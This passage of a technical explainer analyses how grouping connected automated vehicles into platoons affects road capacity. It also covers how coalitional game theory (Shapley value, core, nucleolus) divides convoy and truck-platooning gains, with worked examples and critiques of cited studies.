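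The formula also applies only if traffic this dense stays steady. *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2022) calculates that CAVs can keep traffic stable down to an average headway of about 34 metres at 10% penetration and 31 metres at 50%. These distances depend on the drivers and speeds in that study, so they don't carry over directly to the example, but they show that low penetration can limit capacity in a way that counting pairs doesn't capture.

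### Platoon intensity and maximum platoon size

Real traffic will usually fall between random order and perfect grouping. Researchers describe where it falls with a platoon intensity, a measure of how strongly CAVs cluster, though their definitions differ. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling traffic capacity in the mixed HV and CAV environment*, use clustering intensity, $E$. It is the number of CAV-behind-CAV pairs divided by the number of CAVs, or equivalently the chance that the vehicle behind a randomly chosen CAV is also a CAV. One could measure it on a real road by recording each vehicle's type in order.

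Random order gives $E = p$, and complete clustering gives $E = 1$. At penetration rates up to 50%, $E$ can be as low as zero. Above that, there are too few human drivers to separate all the CAVs, so $E$ cannot fall below $(2p-1)/p$. Unlike $E$, the platoon rate also counts leaders, so if all CAVs travelled in isolated pairs, the platoon rate would be 1 but $E$ would be 0.5.

A fraction $pE$ of all vehicles are then CAVs following other CAVs, so the mean spacing in the running example becomes $39.2 - 10pE$. Both earlier formulas are special cases of this one.

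Clustering does not always help. To bring two separated CAVs together, one has to replace a human-behind-CAV pair and a CAV-behind-human pair with a human-behind-human pair and a CAV-behind-CAV pair. This shortens the mean headway only if

$$h_{HH} + h_{CC} < h_{HC} + h_{CH} .$$

One of Li and colleagues' headway sets breaks this condition. In it, human drivers stay 2.0 seconds behind each other but only 1.2 seconds behind a CAV, while CAVs stay 1.0 second behind a human driver and 0.8 seconds behind another CAV. An isolated CAV therefore shortens two headways, its own and that of the driver behind. At 50% penetration, alternating CAVs and human drivers would give about 3,270 vehicles per hour, and complete clustering about 2,570. Whether drivers would follow a CAV that much more closely than they follow each other is an open question, and whether clustering raises or lowers throughput depends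 on the answer.

Platoons also need a maximum size, because radio range is finite and disturbances can build up along a long line. A CAV that arrives behind a full platoon has to start a new one and keep a longer gap. Li and colleagues handle this with a Markov chain, in which the type of each vehicle depends only on the type of the one ahead. A CAV group continues with probability $E$ and ends with probability $1-E$. With a maximum size $L$, the share of vehicles that follow at the short gap inside a platoon is

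$$p_{CC} = pE\,\frac{1-E^{L-1}}{1-E^{L}} \quad (E<1), \qquad p_{CC} = p\,\frac{L-1}{L} \quad (E=1).$$

At 50% penetration and random order, half of all groups are single CAVs, a quarter are pairs, and only one in 32 has six or more vehicles. A limit on platoon size therefore has little effect unless the CAVs cluster. The next table applies the formula to the running example at 50% penetration, with 39.2 metres for a CAV behind a full platoon.

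| Maximum platoon size | Random order (vehicles per hour) | Complete clustering (vehicles per hour) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,918 | 1,962 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1,953 | 2,031 | 4.0% |
| 6 | 1,960 | 2,055 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1,962 | 2,075 | 5.8% |
| No limit | 1,962 | 2,105 | 7.3% |

The leader of each full platoon does not get a short gap, so the share of CAVs with one is a half in platoons of two, three quarters in platoons of four and five sixths in platoons of six. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few vehicles added to a platoon.

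Li and colleagues also try three sets of headways with platoons of at most five. In their "aggressive" set the technology is mature, and headways are 0.8 seconds within a platoon, 1.0 behind a full platoon, 1.6 for a CAV behind a human driver and 1.8 for a human driver behind a CAV. The "moderate" set has 1.0 second within a platoon, 1.5 behind a full one and 2.0 everywhere else. The "conservative" set has CAVs so cautious that they keep 2.2 seconds even within a platoon and 2.8 behind a human driver. Human drivers keep 2.0 seconds behind each other in all three, which gives a lane without CAVs 1,800 vehicles per hour. At 50% penetration the capacity formula gives:

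| Headways | CAVs fully dispersed | Random order | CAVs fully clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2,118 | 2,320 | 2,535 |
| Moderate | 1,800 | 2,052 | 2,323 |
| Conservative | 1,385 | 1,530 | 1,690 |

Clustering raises capacity by 9% to 13% over random order. This is more than in the running example, mainly because the headway within a platoon is at most half the human headway in the first two sets. Clustering also helps in the conservative set, but however well the cautious CAVs group, the lane carries fewer vehicles than it would without any CAVs.

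Li and colleagues report that ignoring the size limit can overstate the upper bound on capacity by up to 29.1% and the lower bound by up to 21.4%, but nearly all of this difference comes from using different headways in the two cases. A human driver behind a CAV keeps 1.2 seconds in the unlimited case and 1.8 seconds in the limited one. If the headways stay fixed at the limited case's values, lifting the limit of five raises the upper bound at 50% penetration from 2,535 to 2,571, or 1.4%, and leaves the lower bound unchanged.

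Li and colleagues model a single lane with perfect communication and no lane changes. They suggest that lane changing may keep real traffic from reaching the best vehicle orders, and so from reaching the upper bounds.

### The 89% rise in "Unlocking Mutual Gains"

*Unlocking Mutual Gains* (Malik, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger figure. It combines a flow model with a coalition game about joining convoys. The flow model is also a weighted sum over headways in a single lane. Human drivers follow the IDM with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. A CAV keeps 1.1 seconds if it travels alone or leads a coalition behind a human driver, 1.0 second if it leads a coalition behind a full coalition, and 0.6 seconds as a follower inside a coalition. Malik, Khan and colleagues calculate the flow results from these formulas at steady speed, without simulating any vehicles.

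Malik and colleagues varied the maximum coalition size from 2 to 14, found little benefit beyond six, and recommend four to six vehicles. With 99% CAVs and the stated free-flow speed of 55 km/h, their equations give peak flows of about 2,740 vehicles per hour for a maximum of two, 2,970 for four, 3,050 for six and 3,150 for fourteen. The gains diminish, but the equations include no penalty for larger platoons. The case for stopping at six depends on stability, and here they cite an earlier analysis by Yao and colleagues, which found that larger platoons raise capacity but weaken stability. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) also cites work in which capacity may fall once platoons pass a critical size.

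The paper reports a maximum flow of 2,296 vehicles per hour at 50% penetration and zero coalition intensity, and 4,339 at 99% penetration and full intensity. This 89% rise doesn't isolate the effect of coalitions, because the share of CAVs also nearly doubles between the two cases.

There is also a problem with units. The equations reproduce both published flows only if the free-flow speed of 55 is in metres per second, which is 198 km/h. The higher flow then occurs at about 180 km/h, too fast for an urban road. With a free-flow speed of 55 km/h, the same equations give flows of about 1,730 and 3,050, a rise of 76%.

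With the speed corrected, one can take the rise apart:

- Going from 50% to 99% penetration with no coalitions at all raises the peak flow from about 1,730 to 2,240, or 29%. Some of this comes from removing IDM drivers, whose gaps stretch as they approach the speed limit.
- Letting the CAVs at 99% penetration form coalitions, and so use the 0.6-second gap, raises it from 2,240 to 3,050, or 36%.
- At 50% penetration, coalitions raise the flow only from about 1,730 to 1,840, or 6%.

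The 6% gain comes from more CAVs closing the gap to a CAV they already happen to follow. Malik and colleagues define coalition intensity as the share of CAVs that travel in a coalition, but their equations keep the vehicles in random order at every intensity, so a higher intensity doesn't improve the grouping. If the CAVs at 50% penetration also sorted themselves into full platoons of six, the same headways would give about 1,930 vehicles per hour, another 5%.

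The model's "safe stopping distance" of 2 metres is misnamed, because in the equations it is the standstill distance $s_0$, for which 2 metres is an ordinary value. Stopping from 55 km/h within 2 metres would require a deceleration of about 6 $g$. At that speed, the gap inside a coalition is 11.2 metres, which is the 2 metres plus the distance travelled in 0.6 seconds. This is too short for a car to stop behind a stationary obstacle, so a follower depends on the car ahead also needing some distance to stop.

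Malik and colleagues varied this distance from 1 to 3.5 metres and called 2 metres optimal. In their model, flow falls as the distance grows, by about 5% per extra metre in a lane of coalitions at 55 km/h, but no term represents collision risk. The choice of 2 metres is therefore a judgement about safety that can't be tested with this model.

The paper presents its model as one of urban traffic, where extra lane capacity may not help much. *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (2015) argues that intersections limit the throughput of a city network, so shorter gaps between cars help only if they let more cars through each green light. In its example, four cars in a queue of eleven keep a 2-second headway and the other seven, which are connected, keep 0.75 seconds, for a mean of 1.2 seconds. The queue then discharges about 1.67 times as fast as one with only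 regular cars, compared with 2.67 times if every car is connected.

### Dedicated lanes

A road authority can group CAVs without negotiation between vehicles by reserving a lane for them. Every CAV in that lane follows another CAV, and the lane can carry 2,466 vehicles per hour in the running example. However, human drivers can't use the lane, even when the CAVs leave part of it empty.

Take a road with $n$ lanes, one of them reserved, and too few CAVs to fill it. The human drivers fill the other $n-1$ lanes first, at 1,837 vehicles per hour each. If the mix of vehicles that want to use the road stays the same, the whole road then carries

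$$Q = \frac{1{,}837\,(n-1)}{1-p} .$$

If one lane of a two-lane road is reserved for CAVs and 25% of vehicles are CAVs, the road can carry about 2,450 vehicles per hour. Without the reservation, it can carry about 3,730 with CAVs and human-driven vehicles in random order, so reserving the lane cuts capacity by about a third. The reserved lane is mostly empty while human drivers queue in the other one.

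| Lanes in one direction | Penetration at which one reserved lane breaks even | Penetration at which it is just full | Gain over random order when just full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 57% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 35% | 40% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 26% | 31% | 5.9% |

A reserved lane thus wastes road space at all the penetration rates early deployment would pass through, unless the road is wide or traffic is so light that capacity doesn't matter. At best it achieves perfect grouping, so the ceiling of about 7% still applies. Once the lane is full, additional CAVs have to share the general lanes, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as penetration approaches 100%.

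A larger difference between the two spacings raises the maximum gain from reserving a lane, but it barely helps when CAVs are few. With the 0.6-second gap, the reserved lane could carry about 3,400 vehicles per hour, but at 25% penetration on two lanes, human drivers would still limit throughput to 2,450. The calculation also ignores the lane changes CAVs must make to enter the reserved lane and to leave it before an exit. An authority could avoid the unused space in a reserved lane by encouraging CAVs to use one lane while leaving it open to everyone, but human drivers would then break up some of the platoons.

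## How vehicles decide to join a convoy and share its gains

On a road without a reserved lane, CAVs travel in groups by chance, or because the benefits of joining a group outweigh the drawbacks. Joining can mean changing lanes, speeding up to catch the group, or accepting a speed that suits the other members better. The benefits are also uneven. In a line of trucks, for instance, the followers save fuel but the leader saves very little. Researchers can use coalitional game theory to work out which groups can form and how their members could divide the gain so that nobody leaves.

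The survey *How Do Autonomous Vehicles Decide?* (2022) contrasts coalitional game theory with non-cooperative game theory, in which each player chooses a strategy independently and cannot make binding agreements. Coalitional games assume that agreements are binding, so CAVs need someone to enforce what they agree as well as a way to exchange messages.

### Coalitional games and the Shapley value

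*Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* (Bai, Ru and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A coalitional game has a finite set $\mathcal{N}$ of players and a characteristic function $v$, which gives the value $v(S)$ that any group $S$ of players can obtain by cooperating. The empty group has value zero. The game has transferable utility if the members of a group can divide its value in any way they choose, as they can with money.

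Call player $i$'s share $x_i$. A division is individually rational if every player gets at least what it could obtain alone, so that $x_i \ge v(\{i\})$. Groups can also leave, however. The core is the set of divisions that hand out the full value and give no group a reason to break away:

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}} x_i = v(\mathcal{N}), \qquad \sum_{i\in S} x_i \ge v(S)\ \text{ for every } S\subseteq\mathcal{N}.$$

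Suppose vehicles A, B and C could form a convoy. Each is worth 0 alone. A and B together are worth 4, A and C are worth 4, B and C are worth 2, and all three are worth 9. A vehicle's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over all six orders in which the vehicles could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 5 |
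| A, C, B | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The general formula for $n$ players does the same averaging without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before player $i$. For A, it is 1/3 when nobody has joined before it, 1/6 when only B has, 1/6 when only C has and 1/3 when both have, which gives $\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{7}{3}=3.67$.

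No pair would do better by leaving. A and B together receive 6.33 but could obtain only 4 on their own, and the same holds for A and C. B and C together receive 5.33 but could obtain only 2. The Shapley division is therefore in the core.

That depends on the third vehicle adding a lot. If the full convoy were worth 5.25 and the pairs kept their values, the Shapley shares would be 2.42, 1.42 and 1.42. A and B would then receive 3.83 together but could get 4 by dropping C, so the Shapley division would be unstable, although a stable division would still exist. If the full convoy were worth less than 5, no division would be stable. The values of the three pairs add up to 10, and each vehicle belongs to two pairs, so the convoy must be worth at least 5 to give every pair as much as it could get on its own.

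The nucleolus is another way to divide the value. A group's surplus is what its members receive minus what the group could obtain on its own. The nucleolus makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the original example it gives A 4 and the others 2.5 each, which raises the smallest surplus from 2.33 under the Shapley division to 2.5. Whenever the core contains any division, it contains the nucleolus, so the nucleolus is safer when members might leave. The Shapley value is easier to defend as fair, because each member's share reflects what it contributes.

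### Joining, leaving, merging and splitting on a highway

In an early application for human drivers, *Convoy driving through ad-hoc coalition formation* (Khan and Bölöni, 2005) proposed a wireless "Convoy Driving Device" that helps a driver decide whether to join or leave a convoy. The device also influences the convoy's speed and formation, and handles convoys that merge or split. According to a later comparison of convoy games, the decision uses the vehicle's current speed, the driver's preferred speed, the speed the convoy offers and a minimum acceptable utility. The test had five vehicles with different speeds and a radio range of 20 metres, so only vehicles already close together could negotiate.

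A made-up rule with the same inputs can produce all four events. In this rule, a driver's utility is 1 minus the relative difference between actual and desired speed, and no driver accepts a utility below 0.9 in a convoy.

- Joining: a driver who wants 110 km/h is stuck at 90, with a utility of 0.82. A convoy offers 100, which is worth 0.91, so the driver joins.
- Leaving: the convoy slows to 95. The driver's utility falls to 0.86, below the minimum, and the driver leaves.
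- Merging: convoys travelling at 100 and 104 km/h meet and could continue together at 102. They merge if every member's utility stays at or above 0.9.
- Splitting: a convoy speeds up to 106. Members who want 110 are happier, but those who want 95 drop to 0.88. They fall back and form a slower convoy.

All four decisions depend on the convoy's speed, so it matters who sets it. In his dissertation, *Coalition Formation And Teamwork In Embodied Agents*, Khan (2007) introduced ways for members to influence the speed and found that the resulting convoys had higher utility for their participants.

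*A study of collaborative influence mechanisms for highway convoy driving* (Khan, Turgut and Bölöni, 2008) compared three ways of setting the speed. In the first, each vehicle adapts its speed to the leader's, as human drivers do and as intelligent cruise control does when it automatically follows the vehicle ahead. The other two are collaborative and need messages between vehicles. Compared with the first, both put more vehicles in convoys, raised the average speed and reduced overtaking. The first is a good baseline because vehicles can form convoys in all three cases and only the way of choosing the speed differs.

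A small example shows why one change should improve all three measures. Three drivers want to travel at 95, 105 and 115 km/h, the slowest is in front, and each will accept a speed within 15 km/h of the one they want. If everyone matches the leader's speed, the third driver overtakes the other two and leaves, so the convoy has two members and the mean speed of the three cars is about 102 km/h. If the convoy instead travels at the average of the desired speeds, 105 km/h, all three stay, nobody overtakes and the mean speed is 105 km/h. With the fastest driver in front, matching the leader would give a mean speed of 108 km/h, so the gain in mean speed depends on slow vehicles leading, which they often will because queues form behind them.

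Choosing the best set of convoys is harder than deciding whether to join one, because the number of possible groupings grows quickly. Five vehicles can divide into groups in 52 ways, and ten vehicles in 115,975. *Dynamic coalition structure generation for autonomous connected vehicles* (2017) avoids searching them all by giving each convoy a leader and splitting the decision into two phases. The leaders first communicate to find out whether merging two convoys would be beneficial. Each leader then decides whether to grant its members' requests to leave, to join or to form a new convoy. The method needs no central computer, but a series of merges that each make sense locally can miss a better grouping that would require several vehicles to move at once.

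### Two games for city streets

*Should Autonomous Vehicles Collaborate in a Complex Urban Environment or Not?* (Malik, Khan and colleagues, 2023) moves the problem to city streets and uses a much broader utility. Every vehicle in its game is a CAV, belongs to at most one convoy at a time and can join only at the back. A vehicle's utility combines how long it could stay with the convoy and what it would gain and lose by joining. How long it could stay depends on the length of the shared route, the difference in speed, the time left to the destination and the complexity of the surroundings. The gains are in fuel, travel time, safety and comfort. The paper measures safety by the time to collision with the vehicle ahead, and comfort by how abruptly the acceleration changes.

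Each vehicle makes three decisions. It decides whether to join a convoy by comparing its utility alone with its utility in the convoy, chooses the best convoy if several are available, and helps decide whether two convoys should merge, which depends on the utility of the combined group. Limits on speed, comfort, safety and convoy size rule out some options.

In their five-vehicle example, utilities range from 3.0 to 4.0 for vehicles travelling alone and from 4.36 to 5.0 under the Shapley division. Every vehicle does better in the convoy, and the total rises by 34%, from 17.44 to 23.30. The nucleolus shares for the same vehicles add up to only 22.29, although both methods divide the full value of the group and should give equal totals. The largest share in each list is exactly 5.0, which suggests that the lists were rescaled separately, in which case the 34% has no clear meaning.

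Part of the fuel saving also comes from the model's assumptions. The model gives a car a drag coefficient of 0.27 alone and 0.23 in a convoy, which is reasonable. It also lowers the rolling resistance coefficient from 0.015 to 0.010, although driving behind another car doesn't change the tyres or the road. At 50 km/h, these settings cut the force resisting a 1,200-kilogram car from about 238 to 171 newtons, or 28%, before any adjustment for the distance between vehicles. With the same rolling resistance in both cases, the cut would be 3.5%.

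In the second game, part of *Unlocking Mutual Gains*, Malik and colleagues kept fuel and travel time and replaced safety and comfort with three discounts. A road authority would reduce tolls and traffic fines for vehicles in convoys, and insurers would reduce premiums. The rates favour convoys of four to six vehicles travelling at 50 to 55 km/h:

| Discount | Rate for a favoured convoy | Main adjustments |
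|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 17% after 100 km in convoys, rising to 35% after 200 km | 10 percentage points lower after an accident |
| Traffic fines | 25% at peak times, 20% at other times | 2 points lower per vehicle above six; 3 to 9 points lower outside the speed range |
| Tolls | 22% | Lower base rate and 2 points off per vehicle above six; 5 to 8 points lower at higher speeds |

Malik and colleagues assumed these incentives. No insurer or road authority in the study offered them, and nobody observed how drivers or vehicle owners would respond. The paper acknowledges that it did not model how authorities and insurers would calculate and provide the discounts. The fine discount is worth nothing to a CAV that obeys the traffic rules, and it weakens the penalty for one that doesn't. The insurance discount starts only after 100 kilometres in convoys, which takes almost two hours at 55 km/h,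 so a vehicle in a city would have to accumulate the distance over many trips.

Joining a convoy carries three penalties. The lane-change penalty is zero if the vehicle is already in the convoy's lane, rises in proportion to the distance needed if it must change lanes once, and rises with the square of the distance if it must change more than once. The catch-up penalty is the time needed to close the gap, which equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. A vehicle 200 metres behind a convoy and travelling 10 km/h faster needs 72 seconds. The speed-matching penalty is proportional to the relative difference between the two speeds. It is only about 0.02 with the standard settings, in which the vehicle travels at 45 km/h and the convoy at 55 km/h. At those speeds, a vehicle behind the convoy would have to speed up to catch it.

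The same speeds explain the time saving. A 60-kilometre trip takes 80 minutes at 45 km/h and about 65 minutes at 55 km/h, but a lone CAV driving at 55 km/h would arrive just as soon. The travel-time formula adds the convoy's length to the distance, so with equal speeds and stops, a convoy takes a few seconds longer than a single vehicle. A real time saving would have to come from smoother traffic or fewer stops, which are both fixed inputs to the game.

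Malik and colleagues found that utility grew with the time spent in a convoy for about 30 minutes and then slowly declined. In a convoy of six, the Shapley shares ranged from 3.0 to 4.85, and the vehicle with the longest shared route and low joining costs received the most. That ordering is plausible whatever the discounts are, because a member that stays longer gives the others more time to benefit, but the sizes of the shares depend on the assumed rates and on the paper's weights for each kind of benefit. The group later published a highway version in *Autonomous convoy driving* (Malik, Khan and colleagues, 2025).

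### Why a platoon leader may need payment

Truck platoons save energy, a benefit that is easier to express in money. A truck driving close behind another meets less air resistance, and Bai and colleagues cite field tests in which followers saved 10% to 18% of their energy. The leader saved less than 2% when the gap was over 15 metres. If the trucks belong to competing companies, each company would rather have its truck follow than lead.

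*Game Theoretic Models for Profit-Sharing in Multi-fleet Platoons* (Johansson and Mårtensson, 2022) gives an example in which trucks travel 200 kilometres and burn 0.35 litres per kilometre, and fuel costs 15 Swedish kronor (SEK) per litre. A follower saves 10% of its fuel, worth 105 SEK, and the leader saves nothing.

The simplest remedy is for the followers to pay the leader. If a follower gains $R^f$ and a leader $R^l$ in a platoon of $n$ trucks, each follower pays

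$$\frac{R^f-R^l}{n} .$$

In a platoon of three, each follower pays the leader 35 SEK, and all three trucks gain 70 SEK. In a platoon of five, each follower pays 21 SEK, and all five gain 84 SEK. Each truck gains more in a larger platoon because more followers share the cost of having a leader that saves nothing.

Johansson and Mårtensson compared this even split with three other arrangements. In a score system, trucks earn points for leading and lose them for following, and the truck with the lowest score leads. In a market, some trucks set a price for being followed and the others choose whom to follow. In the cooperative arrangement, which suits a single company, all trucks try to maximise the joint profit. In the simulation, up to 29 trucks planned to leave within the same half-hour, and each could leave up to 10 minutes late at a cost of 10 SEK per minute. Trucks that left at the same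 time formed a platoon. For each arrangement, trucks revised their choices one at a time until none could gain by changing its own, which is a Nash equilibrium.

The cooperative arrangement gave the highest average utility, with the even split close behind. The score system came third. The market came fourth because followers spread out over several sellers when they could have travelled together. Average utility was lowest when vehicles left at their planned times and formed platoons only by coincidence.

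The even split falls short of full cooperation because a truck that waits bears the whole cost of waiting but gets only part of the benefit. If two trucks plan to leave a few minutes apart, a platoon would save them 105 SEK in total, which justifies a delay of up to 10 minutes. The truck that waits would get only 52.50 SEK, so it will wait at most 5 minutes. If four trucks are already travelling together, a fifth would get 84 SEK and will wait up to 8 minutes. The difference shrinks as platoons grow, which is probably why the even split came so close to full cooperation.

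The score system's weaker result depends partly on how much companies value points. In the simulation, a full point was worth a quarter of a follower's saving, and a leader earned less than one point per trip. Leading was therefore worth at most about 26 SEK, which was too little to justify waiting even three minutes. Companies might value points more if they trusted the system and expected to follow often enough later.

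### When members have a reason to leave

An even split treats every member alike, but a group of trucks may still be able to do better alone. For identical trucks, the definition of the core gives a test for this. If each follower saves $\epsilon$ and the leader saves nothing, a platoon of $m$ trucks is worth $(m-1)\,\epsilon$. Removing any truck from a platoon of two or more reduces its value by $\epsilon$, even if that truck is the leader, because another can take over the lead. The others will therefore accept a truck's share only if it is at most $\epsilon$. Conversely, if the trucks divide the whole saving and every share is between 0 and $\epsilon$, no group can gain by leaving.

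In the Swedish example, three trucks have 210 SEK to divide. An even split gives each truck 70 and passes the test, because the two followers get 140 together but would have only 105 if they left as a pair. The leader's share could be as high as 105, since any more would leave the followers with less than they would have as a pair. Giving the leader nothing also passes, because a truck driving alone saves nothing either. A platoon can therefore be formally stable even when its leader gains nothing by joining.

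Bai and colleagues extended the analysis to platoons that mix diesel and electric trucks. A following electric truck typically saves less money than a following diesel truck, so the total is highest if an electric truck leads. With $N_e$ electric and $N_f$ diesel trucks, $N$ in all, and savings $\epsilon_e < \epsilon_f$, the Shapley value has a simple form:

$$\phi_{\text{diesel}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\epsilon_f, \qquad \phi_{\text{electric}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N_e}\right)\epsilon_e + \frac{N_f}{N N_e}\,\epsilon_f .$$

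The second part of the electric truck's share rewards it for letting all the diesel trucks follow. This reward can be so large that the other trucks would do better without it. Suppose four diesel trucks would save 105 SEK each as followers and two electric trucks would save 60 each. The whole platoon saves 480 SEK, and the Shapley value gives each diesel truck 87.50 and each electric truck 65. The four diesel trucks and one electric truck would then receive 415 SEK in total, but they would save 420 without the other electric truck, so they would gain 5 SEK by leaving it behind. An even split is worse here because it gives each truck 80 SEK, and the same five trucks would receive only 400.

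For such cases, Bai and colleagues constructed a division that stays in the core and is as close as possible to the Shapley value, measured by the average relative difference. Fairness in the Shapley sense can conflict with stability, but the example needs only a small compromise. Lowering each electric truck's share to 60 and raising each diesel truck's to 90 would be enough to make the division stable.

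Followers who can't negotiate as a group can be charged more than the stability test permits. In Johansson and Mårtensson's market, a truck can follow a different seller or travel alone, but two followers cannot leave together to form their own platoon. A leader with two followers could therefore charge each of them 63 SEK, a price the market allows, and collect 126 SEK, while the core would limit the total to 105 SEK.

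Merging two platoons is always worthwhile in this model, up to the maximum platoon size, because the combined platoon needs one leader fewer. *Optimal Platoon Formation and Stable Benefit Allocation in Mixed-Energy Truck Fleets* (2025) proves that when there are more trucks than one platoon can hold, the best grouping is the one in which leaders forgo the least saving. For example, fourteen identical trucks with a limit of six per platoon need at least three platoons, which leaves 11 followers and saves 1,155 SEK, compared with 735 SEK for seven pairs.

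These results assume that all the trucks are at the same depot, ready to leave and bound for the same place. On a motorway, platoon members take different exits. *Real-Time Cross-Fleet Pareto-Improving Truck Platoon Coordination* (2022) allows a platoon to split on the way, so it calculates the saving separately for each stretch of road and divides it equally among the trucks in the platoon there. A company with two of the three trucks on a stretch therefore gets two thirds of the saving.

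### Private gains and road capacity

Most of this research measures how much convoy members gain. Khan and Bölöni cite higher throughput as a reason for convoy driving, but their vehicles decide whether to join based on speeds and a utility threshold. The 2008 follow-up reports convoy membership, mean speed and overtakings. The first urban game reports utility, fuel, travel time, safety and comfort. The truck studies report financial results and, in the KTH simulation, the share of trucks that follow. Only *Unlocking Mutual Gains* also reports traffic flows, which it calculates in a separate model rather than by counting vehicles.

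The flow model in that study takes the share of CAVs in convoys as an input rather than using the game to predict it, so doubling the toll discount would raise the utility of joining but leave the calculated flow unchanged. The utility tests also assume that every vehicle is a CAV, so they can't show how often a vehicle in mixed traffic would gain from joining a convoy.

In a standard coalitional game, the value of a group depends only on its members, and *Should Autonomous Vehicles Collaborate in a Complex Urban Environment or Not?* makes this an explicit assumption. But higher throughput mostly benefits people outside the group. When a CAV closes up behind another and frees 10 metres of road, as in the previous section's running example, the drivers queuing behind can use the space, and the CAV itself gains little. Vehicles that consider only their own fuel and time may therefore form fewer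 convoys than would be best for traffic. They may also join a convoy when the lane changes needed to reach it delay others by more than the members gain.

A discount could correct for this if the authority set it equal to the net benefit to other road users. The urban game's toll and fine discounts of 20% to 25% are not based on such a calculation. Estimating that benefit would require a traffic simulation that includes human drivers, run with and without the convoys that a given discount produces.

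In the KTH simulation, when there were more than eight trucks, the score system produced a higher share of followers than either the even split or full cooperation, but a lower average utility. Johansson and Mårtensson explain that fewer, larger platoons can mean more waiting. The companies would choose the even split, while a road operator interested only in short gaps might prefer the score system.

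## Coalitions formed for a single lane change or merge

A convoy may last many minutes, but CAVs can also form a coalition for the few seconds of a single merge or lane change. The members decide together who speeds up, who brakes and who moves over. Usually one of them must make room without benefiting directly, so it needs an incentive to take part, much as a platoon leader does.

### A merging game with three players

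Hang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone*, worked out such a game for a motorway with two main lanes and an on-ramp. The players are three CAVs. V1 is on the ramp and has to enter the nearer main lane. V2 is in that lane, almost level with V1, and can brake, speed up or move to the far lane. V3 is in the far lane, so V2's options depend on what V3 does. The vehicles ahead of them limit their speed and spacing but aren't players, and the game doesn't include the vehicles behind them.

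Each player $i$ has a cost to minimise:

$$J_i = w_s J_s + w_c J_c + w_e J_e .$$

The safety cost $J_s$ grows with the inverse square of the gap to the vehicle ahead and with the square of the closing speed. It also covers the neighbouring vehicle during a lane change, and any drift from the centre of the lane. The comfort cost $J_c$ grows with the square of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The efficiency cost $J_e$ is proportional to the square of the difference between the vehicle's speed and the speed it could be doing, which is the lower of the speed limit and the speed of the vehicle ahead. The weights depend on driving style:

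| Weight | Conservative style | Moderate style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety $w_s$ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Comfort $w_c$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Efficiency $w_e$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Driving 5 metres per second too slowly therefore costs an aggressive vehicle four times as much as a moderate one.

The players can group themselves in four ways:

- All three act alone, which is the non-cooperative baseline.
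- Two cooperate, for example V1 and V2, and the third acts alone.
- All three form one coalition.
- All three positions cooperate, but some are held by several vehicles that act as one player. If V4 follows V1 down the ramp, V4 copies V1's decisions after the time it needs to cover the gap between them.

The procedure for choosing among these starts with the full coalition. Neighbours in the same lane first combine into one player if they are close together and have the same weights. Each player then leaves if its cost would be higher in the coalition than alone (individual rationality, as in the convoy games). If one player leaves, the other two stay together. If two or more leave, everyone acts alone. A second rule allows coalitions to merge only if their joint cost is no higher than the sum of their separate costs.

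Once the coalitions are settled, an optimiser finds the actions. It predicts each vehicle's motion five time steps ahead and chooses changes in acceleration and steering for the first two steps, together with a decision to keep or change lane. V3 can only change its speed. Each vehicle has the objective

$$\Lambda_i = \sum_{p=1}^{5}\lVert J_i(p)\rVert_Q^2 + \sum_{q=0}^{1}\lVert u_i(q)\rVert_R^2 ,$$

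where $J_i(p)$ is its predicted cost at step $p$, $u_i(q)$ is the set of control changes at step $q$, and $Q$ and $R$ are weights. The second sum discourages abrupt control. A vehicle on its own minimises its own $\Lambda_i$, while a coalition minimises the sum over its members. Limits on acceleration (4 m/s²), jerk (2 m/s³) and turning radius rule out some solutions. The vehicles carry out the result, and the calculation starts again from their new positions.

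### An aggressive vehicle has reason to leave

In the first case study, V1, V2 and V3 start nearly side by side at 18, 19 and 20 metres per second, at least 50 metres behind vehicles travelling at 26 metres per second. Hang and colleagues compared the full coalition with three vehicles acting alone, first with moderate weights for all three vehicles and then with V1 set to drive aggressively.

| Vehicle | All moderate: alone | All moderate: coalition | V1 aggressive: alone | V1 aggressive: coalition |
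|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 62,598 | 62,196 | 71,527 | 72,903 |
| V2 | 55,560 | 55,086 | 68,933 | 67,071 |
| V3 | 48,521 | 47,983 | 65,914 | 64,297 |
| Total | 166,679 | 165,265 | 206,374 | 204,271 |

When all three vehicles are moderate, the coalition lowers each one's cost by 0.6% to 1.1%. When V1 is aggressive, the coalition lowers the total cost by 1.0% but raises V1's by 1.9%, because V1 drives more slowly than it would alone. V1 therefore has an incentive to leave. V1's driving style also affects costs far more than the coalition does. Without a coalition, changing V1 from moderate to aggressive raises V2's cost by 24% and V3's by 36%, although their own weights stay the same.

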